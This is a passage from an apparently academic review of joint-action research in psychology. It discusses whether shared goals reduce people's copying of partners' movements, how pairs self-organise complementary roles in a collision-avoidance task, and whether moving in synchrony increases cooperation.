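| Parallel | The outcome, my part and your part | Copying persists, or even grows |
| Relational | The outcome and how our parts must fit | Copying weakens or disappears |

Marschner explicitly makes the relational prediction. If the plan includes how the two actions relate, then seeing the partner's action should call up the action that completes it. The other two predictions are looser and rest on the idea that people use the same mental code for actions they see, expect and perform. In a parallel plan, a partner's different action is also represented in that code and competes with one's own. A minimal plan leaves out the partner's movement, so seeing it should have its usual effect.

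### Gripping two bottles at the same moment

Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, studied seven pairs of strangers. Partners sat facing each other, each with a bottle-shaped object much like the one in the grip task, and had to grasp their own objects at the same moment.

Before each trial, one partner heard a high or low tone, which meant "grip the top" or "grip the bottom". The other heard the word "same" or "opposite", and had to watch the partner's hand to know which grip to use. The researchers call the first person the leader and the second the follower, but they never mentioned these roles to the participants, who swapped after every 12 trials. A pair won a trial if both used the correct grip and touched their bottles at nearly the same time. Pairs earned more money for winning more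 trials.

Cameras tracked markers on each person's wrist, thumb and index finger. When leading, people raised their wrists higher on the way to the top of the bottle, and kept them lower on the way to the bottom, than when following. Leaders also opened their fingers less for the precision grip, moved more consistently, and reached peak speed earlier, which gave the partner a longer slow approach to read. Sacheli and her co-workers interpret these unprompted changes as signalling, meaning that people alter a movement to make it easier to predict. But the experiment didn't test people gripping the bottle alone, so part of the difference may come from the followers, because someone still waiting to learn the target can't move towards it as directly as someone who knows it from the start.

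Followers' movements shifted towards those of their leaders. When a follower had to grip the bottom of the bottle, their wrist took a higher path if the leader was reaching for the top than if the leader was also reaching for the bottom. Leaders' movements did not shift towards those of their followers. The effect did not appear when followers gripped the top, perhaps because the hand then has to rise to about the same height whatever the partner does.

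This drift did not make pairs reliably worse at unlike actions. Their touches were 112 ms apart on average when the grips differed and 103 ms when they matched, and they took 472 ms to start moving in both cases. With only seven pairs, the study can't rule out a small disadvantage. Sacheli and colleagues then compared each pair's best-synchronised quarter of trials with its worst, and found the drift towards copying only in the worst. Across single trials, more drift went with poorer synchrony (r = −0.29), which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. They suggest that copying appears when partners fail to combine the two parts into one plan. But the same correlation could also arise if a follower who was slow to read the leader's hand stayed on a middling path for longer and arrived late.

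All the pairs had the joint goal of gripping together on every trial, so the experiment cannot show whether the goal reduced copying. It does show that people still drifted towards their partner's movement even with a joint goal, a live partner and a cash reward.

### Disturbing the brain's part in unlike actions

*Causative role of left aIPS in coding shared goals* adapted the same task to test the role of one brain region. A virtual partner on a screen replaced the leader and replayed grasps recorded from real people. Participants always followed, using the same grip as the partner in some blocks of trials and the opposite grip in others. In half of the trials, the partner switched grips mid-reach, so participants had to keep watching.

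Before the task, the researchers gave participants 20 seconds of magnetic pulses, which dampen activity in the brain area beneath them for some time afterwards. They targeted the left anterior intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe that helps steer the hand towards objects and recognise what other people are reaching for. In the first experiment, 14 people received, in separate sessions, pulses over the sulcus, pulses over the left ventral premotor cortex (which also responds to the sight of someone grasping an object), and a sham treatment. In the second, 12 new people received pulses over the sulcus and over a control site at the top of the head.

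After the pulses over the sulcus, participants synchronised less well with the virtual partner when they used the opposite grip than when they used the same one. They showed no such difference after the premotor pulses or the sham. The second experiment gave the same pattern, although the difference between opposite grips after sulcus stimulation and opposite grips after control-site stimulation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The pulses did not change how people moved their hands, so clumsiness does not explain the effect. The study concludes that the region combines the partner's aim and one's own into a single joint goal, which people need more when the two aims differ.

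This is better evidence than a brain scan, because the researchers changed the region's activity and saw performance change. Its bearing on copying is less clear, because in both experiments participants' hands drifted towards the partner's movement, as followers' hands had in the live task, and the pulses did not affect the drift. The region seems to help people time a different action to a partner's, but nothing suggests that it does so by suppressing copying. It might also help people follow the rule "do the opposite" whatever the rule applies to, which a version of the task with an arrow or a moving dot instead of a hand could have tested.

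### The same movements with and without a joint goal

The most direct test came from a musical task in *Evidence for a dyadic motor plan in joint action* (Sacheli, Arcangeli and Paulesu, 2018). Participants had a small cube that played one note when they gripped its sides and another when they pressed its top, and they took turns with a virtual partner who had a similar cube. In the joint condition, a coloured square indicated which of four melodies they were playing together, with each partner playing every other note. In the control condition, the square indicated which two notes the participant should play over two turns, and the partner's notes did not matter. The pictures and movements were the same in both conditions.

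Each participant's score was their response time divided by their proportion of correct responses, which combines speed and accuracy. In the first experiment, with 25 people, acting unlike the partner worsened the score only when there was no joint melody. The second experiment, with 23 people, had the same result and added blocks in which the partner's cube had its two notes swapped.

| Average score in the second experiment (lower is better) | Separate notes | Joint melody |
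|---|---|---|
| Same movement as the partner | 869 ms | 1,076 ms |
| Different movement | 889 ms | 1,012 ms |
| Partner's notes normal | 881 ms | 959 ms |
| Partner's notes swapped | 877 ms | 1,130 ms |

The joint goal removed one kind of interference and introduced another. When people played separate notes, their partner's movements interfered with their performance, but their partner's notes did not. When they played a melody together, moving differently from their partner did not hurt their performance, but they did much worse when the partner's grip produced the wrong note. Sacheli and colleagues explain this with a *dyadic motor plan*, a single plan covering both people's contributions, which is close to the relational structure. On this view, people use the melody and their experience with the cube to predict which note the partner's hand will produce.

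Predictability does not seem to explain why interference was missing in the joint condition. The square in that condition also told participants what the partner would play, and an expected movement may interfere less than a surprising one. But the partner made the first move of each melody before the square appeared, and in the first experiment interference was missing on those trials too.

*Visuo-motor interference is modulated by task interactivity* (2023) used a live partner who was working for the experimenters. The action the partner had just performed could be identified from participants' hand movements with or without a joint goal, but the partner's influence was weaker when there was one. This is evidence that a joint goal reduces copying, but not that it eliminates it.

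In *Joint action goals reduce visuomotor interference effects from a partner's incongruent actions* (Clarke, McEllin and colleagues, 2019), 72 people watched a hand on a screen lift one of two fingers, then lifted either the same finger or the other one, depending on a number. In one block of trials, two light bulbs came on when the participant and the hand lifted different fingers, as if they had flipped a switch together. In another block, the bulbs stayed dark. Among people who did the block with the joint goal last, lifting a different finger hurt performance less in that block than in the other, but among those who did it first, it hurt performance more.

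Clarke and colleagues take this as partial support for their hypothesis and suggest that people who began with the joint goal carried it over into the second block. A simpler interpretation is practice, because acting differently hurt both groups' performance more in their first block. In that block, the drop in performance, relative to how much it varied between people, was 0.82 with the joint goal and 0.88 without it. Across both blocks and both groups, the joint goal made no difference to the drop. The comparison is also imperfect because the first 36 participants were mistakenly put in the same group, so block order was not randomly assigned.

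A joint goal can even strengthen interference. Schmitz and colleagues describe an experiment by della Gatta and colleagues (2017) in which people drew straight lines while watching someone else draw circles. The circles affected the lines more for people who thought of the line and the circle as parts of one picture than for people who were merely drawing alongside the other person. Something similar happens when one person draws a line with one hand and a circle with the other. The parallel structure predicts this if people plan both drawings as though drawing with their own two hands.

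### Choosing cards and lines

All these studies concern movements, but people can also copy what someone is trying to do with a movement. In 2012 Ondobaka and colleagues found that these two levels of copying interact. Two people took turns to choose the higher or lower of two cards. Participants were faster when their task was to make the same kind of choice as their partner, both higher or both lower. Whether the partner's card lay on the same side as theirs mattered only when both made the same kind of choice. Two later groups did not find this interaction. In all these card studies, the partners' cards lay opposite each other, so both people chose from the same places on the table. People are slower to return their attention to a place where someone has just acted, which makes any effect of side harder to interpret.

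Marschner and colleagues avoided this by putting all four cards in a row, two for the virtual partner and two for the participant. They recruited participants online and divided them into four groups. Two groups had individual goals: one had to match the partner's kind of choice, and the other had to do the opposite. The other two had a joint goal, to complete an ascending or descending run with the partner's card. One had to build an ascending run if the partner took the higher card and a descending run if the partner took the lower one, which required the same key presses as "match". The other had the reverse rule, which required the same key presses as "do the opposite". The individual and joint versions differed only in their wording and in one detail of the feedback, which left only the two chosen cards on the screen when the goal was joint.

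The 192 participants in the card experiment responded in 1,008 ms on average when their rule led them to make the same kind of choice as the partner, and in 1,156 ms when it led them to make the opposite choice. To test whether numbers had made the joint goal too hard to use, Marschner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 188 new people, using lines of different heights instead of cards. Responses were about a fifth faster, but the pattern was the same, with averages of 803 ms for the same kind of choice and 942 ms for the opposite choice.

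| | Same side as the partner | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cards, same kind of choice | 998 ms | 1,017 ms |
| Cards, opposite choice | 1,168 ms | 1,147 ms |
| Lines, same kind of choice | 777 ms | 830 ms |
| Lines, opposite choice | 961 ms | 922 ms |

The effect of side reversed when people had to choose the opposite of what their partner chose. They were then faster with the key on the opposite side, clearly so with the lines (922 ms against 961 ms). Whether people copy a choice therefore seems to determine whether they copy the side. Marschner and colleagues point out that this need not involve a partner. People who have to press a green key for a red light, and a red key for a green one, also become faster when the key is on the opposite side from the light. They seem to apply "do the opposite" to everything, including the side, and the same could happen with cards.

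The joint goal made no reliable difference to any of this. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one statistical model than under another. In both experiments, the best model left out the joint goal. Its Bayes factor against a model in which the joint goal changed the copying of choices was 3.96 with cards and only 1.91 with lines. Against a model containing every possible effect of the joint goal, it was 91.89 with cards and 25.8 with lines.

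The large Bayes factors are easy to overrate, because the fuller model adds several effects at once and Bayes factors penalise a model for each unnecessary one. The evidence that the joint goal does not change how choices and sides interact was only a little over 3 to 1 in each experiment. The evidence that it does not change the copying of choices was weaker still. In the line experiment, the gap between same and opposite choices was larger with the joint goal (181 ms) than without it (96 ms). That difference was not reliable, but it runs against the idea that a joint goal reduces copying.

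### When the partner's choice does not matter

The gap of about 140 ms is also a doubtful measure of copying. It comes from comparing different people who followed different rules, and "do the opposite" is a harder rule than "do the same", whoever they are watching. Marschner removed this problem in three further card experiments. A symbol on the screen told participants with an individual goal to take the higher or the lower card, and those with a joint goal to complete an ascending or a descending run. The partner's choice of higher or lower no longer decided the answer, so the difficulty of a "do the opposite" rule could not explain any advantage for making the same choice.

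| Experiment | Participants | When the symbol appeared | Same choice as the partner | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | After the partner's choice | 1,048 ms | 1,079 ms |
| 2 | 60 | Before the partner's choice | 665 ms | 679 ms |
| 3 | 209 | Before the partner's choice, with one second to answer | 565 ms | 576 ms |

The advantage shrank to between 11 and 31 ms, which suggests that most of the earlier gap came from the difficulty of the rule. But it appeared in every experiment, and the joint goal did not reliably change it in any of them, even when participants knew the goal before seeing their partner act.

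The remaining effect may not be copying. The partner's cards always came from six pairs, in which the higher card was a six, seven or eight and the lower card a three, four or five. The participant's own cards were always one below and one above the card the partner chose, so participants compared fairly large numbers after the partner chose the higher card and fairly small ones after the partner chose the lower card. People tend to pick the larger of two numbers faster when both are large, and the smaller one faster when both are small. This alone would make the "same" choice quicker. If this explains the effect, there was no copying for a joint goal to switch off. An experiment could check by sometimes giving the partner two large numbers or two small ones.

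### Why the experiments disagree

Marschner and colleagues suggest that the partner in their card experiments may not have been enough of a partner. Participants were alone at a computer with a program that always moved first and never adjusted to them, and earlier research has linked mutual adjustment to a sense of acting as a group. But the melody task also used turns and a virtual partner who could not adjust, and there the joint goal did remove interference from unlike movements. In the bottle task, followers still drifted towards copying even though their partners were live and acted at the same moment, so a live partner and simultaneous action cannot by themselves account for the difference in results. The melody partner had a visible hand, whereas the card partner was only a red frame around a card. The card experiments could therefore test the copying of choices and of sides, but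 not of bodily movement.

More plausibly, the instructions failed to create a joint goal. Participants in the melody task spent about 20 minutes learning what to play and then heard a tune that depended on both players, whereas those in the first card experiment read a rule and completed 48 trials. The rule about ascending and descending runs reduces to "do what the partner does" or "do the opposite", and people who noticed this could ignore the runs, as Marschner and colleagues think many did. People given the joint goal also made more mistakes in the line experiment, 4.7 per cent against 3.4 per cent, possibly because some tried the longer rule before dropping it.

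This explanation fits the later experiments less well. In the third, people with the joint goal were 83 ms faster than those with an individual goal (529 ms against 612 ms), so the wording clearly changed how they did the task. Marschner explains that someone who sees the symbol for "ascending" and then the partner's eight knows that the answer is a nine and only has to find it. These participants were using the relation between the two cards, and they still showed the small advantage for the "same" choice. But using the relation does not show that they were trying to make anything with the partner, because they could have done the same sum with a number printed on the screen.

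People may also hold relations in mind only when the benefit justifies the effort. Marschner finds signs of this in two other experiments. In one, participants lifted a finger alone or with a virtual teammate, knowing that one or both members of another pair would imitate them. They made fewer mistakes when the number of imitators matched the number of people acting, as expected if they planned as a pair, but a combined measure of speed and accuracy showed the effect only in the slower participants. In the other, two people pressed keys together to produce chords, and later responded to the same chords with key presses under a new rule. Their performance depended on the combinations they had played as a pair, not on the keys each had pressed. But they did better when the new rule clashed with the old combinations. Marschner suggests that a rule consistent with the old combinations encouraged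 people to keep treating the task as joint, which took effort. That explanation came after an unexpected result and needs its own experiment.

Planning in terms of relations does not affect performance equally in every task. In the second melody experiment, people performed worse with a joint melody than with separate notes even when the partner's cube worked normally, but there was no overall difference in the first. In the fast card task, the relation saved time because it specified exactly which card to look for. Marschner concludes that people adapt the structure of their plan to the task. This is sensible, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers can say beforehand which tasks favour which structure. Marschner suggests that people should be more likely to plan in terms of relations when both partners have to adjust, when they act at the same moment, and when the outcome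 cannot be split into separate contributions, as with a chord.

The results also make more sense if a joint goal changes which part of a partner's action affects people. In the melody task, the goal concerned notes, so the partner's notes began to affect people and the partner's hand movements stopped doing so. In the third of the later card experiments, the advantage for choosing the same side as the partner was 6.6 ms with an individual goal and 1.4 ms with the joint one. That difference was not quite reliable (p = 0.078), but it was in the same direction. The joint goal there concerned which card was higher, and the partner's choice of higher or lower still had an effect. This idea explains existing results, so it needs a new test.

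The joint goals in the card tasks specified how the values of the two chosen cards should relate, but not how the partners' choices of higher or lower should relate. Marschner proposes an experiment in which the joint goal is for one partner to take the higher card and the other the lower. The relational structure would then predict that seeing the partner take the higher card makes it easier to take the lower one.

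## Avoiding a collision without a plan

In the melody, card and bottle tasks, experimenters told people whether to act like their partner or differently. People also coordinate without being told to, and the best-understood examples are people who drift into a common rhythm while rocking in chairs or swinging pendulums. One equation describes these cases well, but it predicts only that two people will make the same movement, together or in turn, so it can't explain how partners come to do different things. Michael Richardson and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati extended it to a task where two people would collide if they made the same movement.

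### Two people, one rhythm

Someone swinging a pendulum repeats a cycle, and an angle between 0 and 360 degrees can mark any point in it. Relative phase is how far apart two people are in that cycle. *Impairments of Social Motor Synchrony Evident in Autism Spectrum Disorder* explains that two pendulums at the same point in their cycles have a relative phase of 0 degrees and are in-phase. Two at opposite points have a relative phase of 180 degrees and are in antiphase.

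Richardson, Marsh and Schmidt, in *Effects of visual and verbal interaction on unintentional interpersonal coordination*, had pairs solve a puzzle together while each person swung a pendulum, with instructions that discouraged them from coordinating the swinging on purpose. *Bodily synchronization underlying joke telling* (Schmidt, Nie and colleagues, 2014) reports that in a number of studies like this, people's swinging, clapping or walking became more synchronised than chance would predict. The review *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony* notes that the relative phases of swinging pendulums tend towards 0 and 180 degrees.

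Haken, Kelso and Bunz first developed the standard model for two hands of one person. It gives the rate at which relative phase, written φ, changes:

dφ/dt = Δω − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ + noise

*Autism and social disconnection in interpersonal rocking* applies the equation to a child and an adult in rocking chairs. Its terms are as follows.

- dφ/dt is the rate of change. When it is zero, the two people stay the same distance apart in the cycle.
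- Δω is the difference between the tempos they would choose if each were alone.
- a sin φ draws the pair towards in-phase.
- 2b sin 2φ draws the pair towards in-phase or antiphase, whichever is nearer.
- The noise stands for small random disturbances.

Suppose both people prefer the same tempo, so that Δω is zero, and that a and b are equal. Both sines are zero at 0 and 180 degrees, so without noise a pair that started at either would stay there. A state is stable if the pair returns to it after a small disturbance. At 10 degrees the relative phase changes at a rate of −0.86a, so it shrinks back towards 0. At 190 degrees the first sine term pushes the pair further from antiphase at 0.17a, but the second pulls it back at 0.68a, so the pair returns to 180. At 90 degrees the second term is zero and the first moves the pair towards in-phase.

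Antiphase is the less stable of the two states. *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement* explains that it is stable only if b is more than a quarter of a. The ratio of b to a falls as people move faster, so a pair in antiphase should switch to in-phase as they speed up. Pairs did switch when experimenters asked them to swing their lower legs in antiphase at increasing speeds.

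If the partners prefer slightly different tempos, the stable states shift a little, and the person with the faster natural tempo runs slightly ahead. If the tempos differ a lot, as with a father and child walking along a beach, first antiphase and then in-phase stops being stable. The pair then lingers near each of these states for a while before drifting on, a pattern that Tognoli, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Coordination Dynamics*, call metastability.

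Even in antiphase, the partners' movements differ only in timing. If the two people swapped places, the pattern would be the same, so neither has a distinct role.

### Two dots on crossing paths

Richardson's team reported the collision task in *Self-organized complementary joint action* (2015). Two people stood back to back, each using a hand-held motion sensor to move a dot on a 50-inch screen that showed both dots. One dot had to go back and forth between the bottom-left and top-right corners, and the other between the bottom-right and top-left. The experimenters told the pair to keep the dots from colliding, but not how.

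In *Behavioral Dynamics of a Collision Avoidance Task*, Eiler, Kallen and colleagues (2015) describe a game in which a pair earned a point for each 40-second trial without a collision. A collision ended the trial, and the game lasted until the pair had 15 points. Twenty-four right-handed undergraduates played in 12 pairs, and the researchers analysed 11 of them. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Watch Where You're Going* (2015), these pairs needed 21 trials on average to reach 15 points, so they failed about six times.

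In this task, both stable rhythms lead to a crash if the dots travel along straight lines, because the paths cross in the middle of the screen. Dots moving in-phase reach the middle together. Dots moving in antiphase do too, because each dot passes the middle twice per cycle, half a cycle apart. A relative phase of 90 degrees would be safest, since one dot would always be at a corner when the other crossed the middle. But pairs drift away from 90 degrees and need practice to learn to hold it, for example with a computer partner programmed to favour that pattern.

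*Modeling Embedded Interpersonal and Multiagent Coordination*, by Richardson, Kallen and colleagues, reports that pairs began with fairly straight lines. By the third or fourth trial, more than 90 per cent of them (all or all but one, in a sample this size) had settled on a pattern in which one person kept to a nearly straight line and the other followed an ellipse, slightly behind. The paper puts the lag at about 10 to 30 degrees, while an earlier conference paper, *Self-Organized Complementary Coordination* (2011), puts it at around 35.

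A lag helps prevent collisions even on straight paths. If two dots swung smoothly along lines at right angles to each other, a lag of 30 degrees would keep them apart by at least 37 per cent of the distance from the middle to a corner. A lag of 10 degrees would reduce that minimum to 12 per cent. The ellipse widens the gap further.

This pattern does change if the two people swap, because only one of them goes round. Their actions also meet the definition of complementary action at the level of movement. Both have the same action goal, to reach two corners in turn, but their paths differ, and one person can keep going straight only because the other goes round. *Behind the Bar* describes a whole-body version, in which pairs served drinks in a virtual bar and walked back and forth between the customers and a refill station. In nearly all pairs, one person took a fairly straight route and the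 other a more circular one.

### Why one partner goes round

In some studies the set-up determines who does what. Schmidt and colleagues chose who would tell a series of knock-knock jokes and who would respond, and over the longer stretches of the exchange the teller's movements led the responder's. In *Dyadic movement synchronization while performing incongruent trajectories requires mutual adaptation*, an obstacle forced one person to take a longer path, and the pair still synchronised because one or both of them adapted. In the collision task the two positions were mirror images, so neither position gave a person more reason than the other to go round.

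To find out what separated the partners, Richardson's team analysed how far each person's movement depended on the other's. The person on the ellipse was influenced more by the partner on the straight line than the other way round. The researchers then built a model in four steps:

1. Each dot swings back and forth along the line between its targets.
2. If it strays sideways, a force like a spring's pulls it back to the line.
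3. Each person's swing draws the other's towards in-phase, as in rocking chairs.
4. Each dot pushes the other away, more strongly the closer they are. Two numbers, γ₁ and γ₂, determine how strongly each person reacts to this push.

With only the first three steps, the dots swing in-phase along straight lines and collide, which is roughly how pairs started out. After the fourth step, the outcome depends on the two strengths.

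| Reaction to the partner's dot | Paths | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ₁ = γ₂ = 0) | Two straight lines | In-phase | Collision |
| Equally strong (γ₁ = γ₂ > 0) | Two similar ellipses | In-phase | No collision if the reactions are strong, but a smaller margin |
| Unequal (γ₁ ≠ γ₂) | One straighter, one more elliptical | The more elliptical path lags | No collision, with a larger margin |

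A single inequality, in how strongly each partner reacts to the push, produces both the difference in paths and the lag. The push bends a dot's path sideways into an ellipse and also holds the dot back along that path, so the partner who reacts more strongly swings wider and falls behind. This opens a gap, and because the push weakens with distance, the other partner has less to avoid and can carry on almost straight, without either of them needing to know that they have divided the task.

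But the researchers chose the values of γ₁ and γ₂, so their simulations show the effects of unequal reactions, not how the reactions became unequal. Some people may be more cautious than others, or a small difference may grow as people respond to each other. The two-agent model in *(Mis)align* (Miao, Dale and Galati, 2023) shows how such a difference could grow. Each simulated agent has a number for how active it is, for example how much it is talking. At every step, this number depends on the agent's own last value, its partner's last value and some noise. The task determines whether each influence is positive, negative or absent.

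Suppose the task makes each agent's activity suppress the other's, and one agent happens to start at 0.2 and the other at 0. Without noise, the equation puts them at 0.18 and −0.2 after one step, and at 0.36 and −0.36 after two. Both follow the same rule, but a small initial difference has sent them in opposite directions. This is only a toy example, since the numbers keep growing without limit in this setting, and pairs in the collision task need not have worked the same way. But it offers a way out of the problem in the Go-and-Defer game, where two players with the same information and the same fixed rule can never take different roles, because people who can see each other move always have some chance difference to build on.

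The consequences of a collision also matter. Eiler and colleagues gave 16 new pairs the same crossing paths, but this time a collision only set off a beep and added to a score that the pair was trying to keep low. The average relative phase was about −5 degrees, compared with about −30 in the original, and both paths were straighter and more alike. Under the model, this suggests that people reacted to each other less strongly and more equally when collisions had milder consequences.

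The comparison has several weaknesses. The new pairs played four trials of two minutes, whereas the original pairs had to complete 10 minutes without a collision, and the new pairs' paths were still becoming more elliptical as they went on. Some of the new pairs also took up different roles. An average lag near zero could also result from opposite lags in different pairs, although the similar paths suggest otherwise. Still, the follow-up shows that people can do fairly well without clearly different roles, as collisions fell from an average of 2.6 in the first trial to 0.6 in the fourth.

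### A shared goal, but no assigned parts

Partners in the collision task acted differently from each other, and the researchers attribute this to the same kind of mutual influence that synchronises pendulums. If they are right, complementary action can arise without a plan, and Knoblich and colleagues are wrong to limit emergent coordination to acting "in similar ways" and to claim that sharing out a task takes planning. Knoblich and colleagues' view could be defended in two ways.

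The first reply is that the pairs did have a plan, because the experimenters gave them the goal of not colliding. Both people knew this goal and benefited from every trial without a collision, which is arguably enough for a minimal plan in the 2011 chapter's sense. The follow-up partly supports this reply, since changing the consequences of a collision changed how people moved. *Coordination and Collective Performance* likewise reports that cooperative goals increase synchrony between people.

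This reply shows that the goal was planned, but not that the roles were. "Don't collide" applies equally to both people and doesn't specify who should go round. *Doing Duo*, a study of a dance, interprets the 2011 chapter as allowing for this through a middle category, emergent coordination within a joint action. The collision task fits that category, except that the pairs needed the emergent coordination to succeed.

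The goal may also not have needed to be shared, since a person can avoid a moving object without thinking of a partner. An experimenter could test this by telling both participants that the other dot was an obstacle controlled by the computer, when in fact the other participant was moving it. If the two still settled into one straight path and one ellipse, a shared goal would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the instruction to work together would have a larger effect than the model allows.

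The second reply is that the pairs made a plan along the way. They could not see each other, and according to *Coordination and Collective Performance* they did not communicate. But they failed about six times on average, and after each failure either person could have thought "I'll go round next time". One of them might also have noticed after a few trials that the partner always went straight, and decided to rely on it. That decision would keep the pattern steady over the remaining trials, just as a difference in reactions would.

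Movement recordings can't rule out deliberate planning. The model shows only that the pattern could arise without a plan, not that it did. Most pairs needed only three or four trials to change, which is slight evidence against planning, but one collision is enough to give an attentive person the idea. Changing partners halfway through would be more informative. People who had decided on a part should try to keep it with a new partner, and two who had both decided to go round would at first both take the ellipse. People who hadn't decided on a part should adjust to whoever is there. However, a person who is more cautious than most would also tend to keep the same part, so the researchers would have to measure caution separately.

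### How sharp the divide is

It is hard to say whether a pair's coordination was planned or emergent if the partners share a goal from the start, fall into roles by reacting to each other, and perhaps later adopt those roles on purpose. Group improvisation in music can mix planned and emergent coordination in a similar way. Goupil, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Shared Intentions Support Coordination During Collective Musical Improvisations*, studied 21 professionals who play free improvisation, in which musicians don't agree in advance on roles, melody, harmony or length, and there is usually no beat. The researchers looked at how trios find an ending together without a score or closing chord to indicate one.

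In the first experiment, each musician played in a separate booth and secretly pressed a pedal when they started looking for an ending. The researchers tested whether the presses within a trio fell closer together than chance would predict. In the second, they sent a hidden prompt through headphones to one, two or all three musicians. The prompt was to find a good ending either to the musician's own part or to the group's whole performance.

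The design separates three explanations. If musicians only need to share the information that the piece is about to end, coordination should improve with the number of prompts, whatever their wording. If it is enough for one musician to think of the group, the prompt about the group should help more than the one about the individual part. If the intention has to be shared, the advantage of the group prompt should depend on how many musicians have received it. Goupil and colleagues measured how close together the musicians stopped and how well their sounds matched. They also asked listeners to rate the recordings and, in a fourth experiment, to judge whether a given player was looking for an ending.

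They conclude that shared intentions arise during the playing and improve coordination beyond the effect of shared information. They also found that musicians signal their intentions to the group, and that such signalling predicts better coordination. The prompts in the second experiment supplied the intentions, so it is evidence about what an intention does once someone has it. The evidence that intentions arise unprompted comes mainly from the pedal presses. Presses that fall close together could also come from three people hearing the same lull and each deciding to stop, and the request to press a pedal may have made the musicians think about endings more than usual.

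Based on these results, Goupil and colleagues argue that improvised and scripted joint actions lie on a continuum, differing only in how much they rely on planned and on emergent mechanisms. This claim is about whole joint actions and does not blur the distinction between the two kinds of mechanism. *And Yet They Act Together*, which studies a grasping task like the one with the bottles, similarly describes an "emergent-planned continuum".

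Martens (2020), in *Doing Things Together*, also objects to the mechanisms. Martens argues that the distinction between "planned" and "emergent" leads researchers to treat them as two separate kinds of joint action, neglect cases that fit neither, and struggle to describe how one turns into the other. Martens compares it with the older division between automatic and controlled processes. Psychologists used to assume that automatic processes were always unintended, unconscious, unstoppable and effortless, but later studies found that these features don't always occur together. For example, a process can be both effortless and intended. Martens therefore treats "planned" and "emergent" as the ends of a spectrum, and proposes several levels of control between them.

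The swerve in the collision task supports this. People swerve to avoid a collision and could presumably stop if the experimenter asked, even though the swerve probably takes little effort after a few minutes of practice and so looks automatic. The follow-up also shows that the goal affects the reactions, since making failure less serious seems to have weakened them. This is awkward for any theory in which intentions explain the goal and an unrelated background explains how movements fit together. *Skilled we-intentionality* makes a similar criticism of the philosopher John Searle, whose account of collective intentions relies on biological capacities to explain how people's actions fit together.

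A spectrum also has a drawback, because a single position on it would blur separate facts about the pair. In the collision task, the instructions set the outcome, nobody assigned the parts, and the timing came from people watching each other's dots. An improvising trio may leave the outcome open and settle on one while playing. It is more useful to ask whether a representation of the joint outcome drives what people do, and to ask this separately for the outcome, the parts and the timing. This keeps the 2011 distinction without giving a whole joint action one label, and it allows for a change from one kind to the other partway through.

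Martens gives an everyday example of such a change. Two people meet on a crowded street and each steps aside to let the other pass, but they step the same way, then both step back, and so on, until they laugh, exchange a few words and sort it out. Studies of walkers, such as *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, treat these mirrored steps as an error that arises from mutual interaction, with each person responding to the other. Martens doubts that anyone can say exactly where acting in parallel ends and joint action begins here. It is easier to say when the two began to plan who would go where, because until they spoke, neither knew which way the other would step.

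## Moving together and helping afterwards

Coordinating with someone can also change how people treat that person afterwards. Most of the research concerns prosocial behaviour, or actions that benefit others, such as helping and sharing. If copying a partner made people kinder and complementing a partner's actions did not, that would be a reason to value copying even in tasks that do not need it.

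Three outcomes are easy to confuse: how well two people coordinate their movements, whether they come to like or trust each other, and whether one gives up time or money to help the other. Removal workers can get a piano down a staircase without a scratch and still dislike each other, and plenty of people like colleagues they would not lend money to.

Different ways of moving together may also have different effects. *Bridging the gap between emotion and joint action* (Bieńkiewicz, Smykovskyi and colleagues, 2021) links synchrony, in which movements align in time, with affiliation. It links cooperation, in which different movements fit together, with more complex, longer-term social goals. But the paper summarises separate literatures and does not test the two against each other.

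### Being copied

The photograph task in which people picked up an assistant's foot-shaking or face-rubbing comes from a 1999 paper by Chartrand and Bargh. In their second experiment, the assistant copied the posture and gestures of some participants but not others, and those she copied liked her more. In 2004, van Baaren and colleagues found that people whose posture an experimenter had copied were more likely to pick up pens the experimenter dropped. They were also more generous towards people who had not copied them.

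When someone copies you, their movement both resembles yours and depends on it, and either could matter. Catmur and Heyes tried to separate the two in a 2013 experiment, which Wan and Fu (2019) summarise in *Temporal predictability promotes prosocial behavior in 5-year-old children*. Participants lifted a hand or a foot while watching hands and feet lift on a screen. For some, lifting a hand reliably made a hand lift on the screen, while for others it reliably made a foot lift. Both groups felt closer to others and were more helpful than people whose movements had no reliable link to the screen, by about the same amount. The effect may therefore come from the dependable response rather than the resemblance. However, the experiment does not cover complementary action, because a foot that lifts after a hand does not complete the hand's action.

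### Walking in step and sharing money

*Synchrony and Cooperation* (Wiltermuth and Heath, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on synchrony. The researchers sent 30 people round a campus in groups of three, some walking in step and others walking normally. A second experimenter then ran what looked like a separate study. Each person secretly chose a number from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on their own number and the lowest in the group. If all three chose 7, each earned $7.80. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 got 60 cents, but choosing 1 guaranteed $4.20.

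Those who had walked in step chose higher numbers in the first round, averaging 5.4 against 3.6, but not reliably higher numbers in the next five. They also felt more connected and trusted each other more. The game rewards everyone for choosing alike, as the two-door game does, so a high number shows confidence in the others rather than generosity. In a second experiment, with 96 people, groups that had sung in time showed a similar effect in the same game, whether or not they had also moved cups to the music.

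The third experiment, with 105 people, tested costly giving. Some groups of three sang parts of the Canadian anthem in time, and some of these groups also moved plastic cups from side to side. In other groups, each person heard the anthem at a different speed, so their singing and cup movements fell out of time. A control group held a cup still and read the words silently. Everyone then played five rounds of a public-goods game, with ten tokens to keep or give in each round. A kept token was worth 50 cents to its owner, and a given one was worth 25 cents to each of the three players. Giving a token therefore cost the giver 25 cents and earned the other two players 50 cents between them.

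| | In time | Out of time | Silent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | $6.49 | $5.79 | $5.96 |
| Tokens given per round, as the pay implies | 6.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Felt on the same team (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Happiness (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

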